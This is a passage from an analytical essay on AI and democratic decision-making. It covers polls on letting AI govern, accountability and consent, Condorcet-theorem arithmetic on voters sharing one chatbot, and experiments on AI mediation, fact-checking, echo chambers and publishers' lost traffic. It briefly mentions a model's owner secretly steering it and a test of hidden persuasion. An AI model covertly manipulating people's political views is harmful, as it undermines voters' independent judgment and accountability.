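Some of these polls ask whether AI would make better decisions, and others ask whether it should have power. A person can believe AI would decide better and still not want it to have power. As the philosopher David Estlund wrote in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone may think an accountant would manage their savings better than they do, and still object if the accountant took control of the account.

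Accountability is one reason to deny AI that authority. Voters can question a representative who closes a hospital and remove them at the next election. If an AI system closed the hospital, ministers could blame the model, and its developer could reply that ministers had chosen to use it. Pickering and colleagues argue that a parliament's legitimacy depends partly on people being able to see which humans are responsible to them. Responsibility would be even harder to trace if the system's owner could secretly steer it.

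Another reason is consent. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if they had a say and can try again, and a more accurate decision-maker doesn't give them that reason. But AI might help with consent in other ways. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asked people about their experiences of a policy issue, and a display showed those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 people, all faced with decisions they didn't favor, exploring the display made the process seem more legitimate.

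Neither argument rules out all delegation. Elected parliaments already let unelected central bankers set interest rates, and a parliament could give an AI system a similar task by law and later take it back. That would preserve consent only if its members still understood the task well enough to know when to take it back, and if a named person was accountable for the AI's results. These conditions would be much harder to meet if AI controlled most policy, as in the Rasmussen question.

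People seem to make this distinction when judging concrete cases. Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 Germans to judge how officials had chosen sites for wind turbines, either on their own or with help from AI. People thought the human process gave citizens' views slightly more weight, but their ratings of the procedure's fairness and the result's quality did not detectably differ. But in one experiment covered by *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), people tended to see decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. In a British experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), using AI for routine tasks raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control.

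### A verdict on present governments?

People who say AI would decide better may mostly be expressing a low opinion of their politicians. In a 2019 poll, a quarter of Europeans preferred AI. Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind the poll, said this "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians" (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, 2019). Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute gave a similar explanation of the American result to The Washington Times (2025). Mistrust of politicians could also lead people to agree with the Global Dialogues question, because someone who thinks badly of AI but worse of parliament should agree with it.

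*Ad Machina*, an experiment with about 2,500 Americans, supports this explanation. Participants said whether AI should set interest rates in place of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Donald Trump had first appointed its chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. Support for AI was higher when people learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Among those whose view of Powell's allegiance changed, the estimated increase was over 45%. People who want AI to replace an opponent may lose interest once their own side is in charge.

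But distrust of government can't be the whole explanation. In Japan, people who trusted their government more were also more willing to let AI make politicians' decisions. In Britain, people who trusted government more were more supportive of AI that assists members of parliament, but trust was not significantly related to support for AI that replaces them.

Using AI more may not make people want more of it in government. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had more than 1,500 workers receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm, then asked them weeks later for their views on using AI in public policy. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), the experience had little effect on the workers' views, but factual information about the technology changed them significantly.

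### Why shared errors matter

If enough voters take a chatbot's advice, it can affect elections without holding any power. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how good advice could lead to worse decisions.

Take a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a bridge needs replacing, and three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter. For n voters who are each right with probability p,

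chance of a right majority = sum, for every h from a bare majority up to n, of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters from n. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't make another more likely to be right. Suppose all 101 follow the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. Each voter improves from 60% to 80%, but they now all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. Its error rate rises from one question in 50 to one in five.

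Well-calibrated trust doesn't prevent this. A voter who knows that the chatbot is right 80% of the time is more likely to vote correctly by following it. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) shows that if all voters reason this way, they ignore an opinion leader who is less accurate than they are and copy one who is more accurate. The more accurate leader can therefore produce the worse result, because a large group that ignores the less accurate one still benefits from its members' independent judgments.

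### Estlund's reply

Voters can follow the same source and still be independent. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives an example with two voters and an opinion leader who is right 80% of the time. Without the leader, each voter is right 55% of the time. By agreeing with the leader slightly more often than chance would predict, each becomes right 60% of the time. Both are right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they are still independent in the sense the theorem requires. If 101 voters could all do this, their majority would be right about 98% of the time instead of about 84%.

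The voters in Estlund's example follow their leader in a strange way, though. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, both are right less often than they would be if they decided separately. Suppose that 101 voters decided separately but were individually as accurate as those in the example, at 62.5% when the leader is right and 50% when the leader is wrong. Their majority would be right about 90% of the time. That is still better than 84%, so Estlund is correct that some deference to a good source can help a group. But it helps less than the example suggests, because even a slight tendency to be wrong together matters in a large group.

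Heavier reliance removes the benefit. In the table, each voter has some probability of following a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Otherwise, they rely on their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time.

| Chance that a voter follows the chatbot | Each voter right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of a very large electorate right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
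| 10% | 62% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 25% | 65% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A large electorate can outvote the chatbot's mistakes only if more than half of all voters get the answer right without it. If voters are right 60% of the time on their own, their chance of following the chatbot must be below one in six, because five sixths of 60% is 50%. For voters who are right 55% of the time, Cato and Inoue give a limit of 9%.

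About 10% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, which is between those two limits. But some of them surely ignored the advice, and they didn't all use the same chatbot, so the theorem currently gives little reason to think that chatbots are deciding elections. Judging by the table, though, the effect could appear well before most voters rely on chatbots.

The 98% also overstates how well elections work without chatbots. Voters already take cues from the same parties, newspapers and television programmes, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated". They prove a different theorem in which large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong. If a more accurate chatbot replaced a television channel that most voters believed and that was right only 70% of the time, the majority would be right more often. Neither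 theorem applies when there is no right answer, as when voters disagree about how much to tax the rich.

### How much variety do a few chatbots provide?

Suppose that every voter follows a chatbot, but that they divide equally among three, each right 80% of the time. If the chatbots' errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of the three are:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 90%.

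With five chatbots, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But chatbots often make the same mistakes. If three chatbots always gave the same answer to half of the questions and erred independently on the rest, the majority would be right only about 85% of the time. If more than half of the voters followed one chatbot, the others would make no difference, and the figure would fall back to 80%. Estlund's argument is therefore least useful when one product dominates or when rival products make the same errors. People can protect some of their independence by forming a view before they ask, and by changing it only when the chatbot gives them a reason they can check.

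### Do chatbots bring political opponents closer?

Experiments suggest that AI can help people find common ground, at least when it is designed to. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain privately wrote down their opinions on divisive questions. One model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators weren't professionals, and the agreements had no practical consequences for the participants.

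AI can also improve political conversations. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired supporters and opponents of gun control in online chats and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved the conversation for the other person and made people more willing to respect opposing views, but didn't change their positions on guns.

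Evidence from fact-checking is more mixed. On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed about 1.7 million of these requests. The two chatbots agreed on only about half of the posts that both checked, and on roughly one in seven, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity. In an accompanying experiment, the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that Grok was the source. Chatbot fact-checks could narrow political divides, but not if each party trusts a different chatbot.

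Many people also doubt AI as a fact-checker. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), two thirds of Americans said they would be unlikely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it, and only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to. Only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Yet about 24% told Verasight they used chatbots to check things they had seen online or heard from someone.

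Chatbots may widen divides if people use them to confirm what they already think. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. The project concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media, but the data are self-reported, and people who confirm a correct belief should feel more certain. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), by Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, provides stronger evidence. When people researched controversial topics, those who used a conversational AI search tool asked more one-sided questions than those who used ordinary web search, and the bias grew when the tool agreed with them.

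### Do chatbots make people think alike?

The best evidence that chatbots make people more alike is about their writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to each other. This resembles the jury example, in which each voter does better but the majority does worse.

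Political opinions can shift in the same way. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour, and others had one that suggested text against. The assistants influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. If most people used an assistant with the same leaning, their opinions could become more alike. It's unclear how much of that similarity would last, because the experiment measured opinions immediately and the eight-week test of hidden persuasion found almost no effect on a political opinion.

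If Republicans asked one chatbot and Democrats another, views might become more alike within each party even as the two parties moved further apart. Nobody has followed voters for long enough to show whether this is happening.

### The institutions that chatbots depend on

A chatbot can answer questions about last night's council meeting only if someone reported on it. Its account of unemployment depends on a statistical office that surveys households, and its medical advice depends on researchers who ran trials. Chatbots can summarise and compare this material, but if they take away the audience that pays for it, they may have less of it to use.

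Readers seem to visit the original pages less when AI answers their questions first. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of the gap may arise because the questions that trigger summaries are often simple enough to need no further reading. Publishers now have to decide whether to let AI companies use their articles and what to charge, which the Reuters Institute, in its 2026 report quoted by GIJN, calls a "thorny distribution dilemma".

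The clearest sign that chatbots can shrink their own sources comes from programming. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Those public answers had been useful training data for language models. Newspapers and statistical offices could be less vulnerable, since subscribers or taxpayers fund many of them, but a local paper that depends on advertising needs visitors.

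Losing trust could harm these institutions even if they kept their audience. The share of Americans who trust federal information about jobs fell from 25% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, and the share who trust federal information about inflation fell from 26% to 18%, according to AP-NORC. Chatbots are not the obvious cause, since President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report and accused the agency of rigging its figures. Britons' trust in news also fell in 2026, but the share of Britons who get news from chatbots didn't grow, so new chatbot users can't explain that fall.

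There is no good causal evidence that using chatbots lowers or raises trust in journalism, official statistics or research. Both are plausible, since people may be reminded of a statistical office's value when a chatbot cites it, but may see the office as unnecessary when a chatbot gives its figures without a source.

The closest experiment is about hiring. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first thought about AI became more critical of human recruiters, while those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. The researchers think citizens might judge governments in the same way, but they tested only recruiters, and thinking about AI is very different from using it every day. In a more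 direct test, researchers would pay a random half of a large group to get their news through a chatbot for several months, then compare how much each half trusted the newspapers and agencies that the chatbot's answers drew on.
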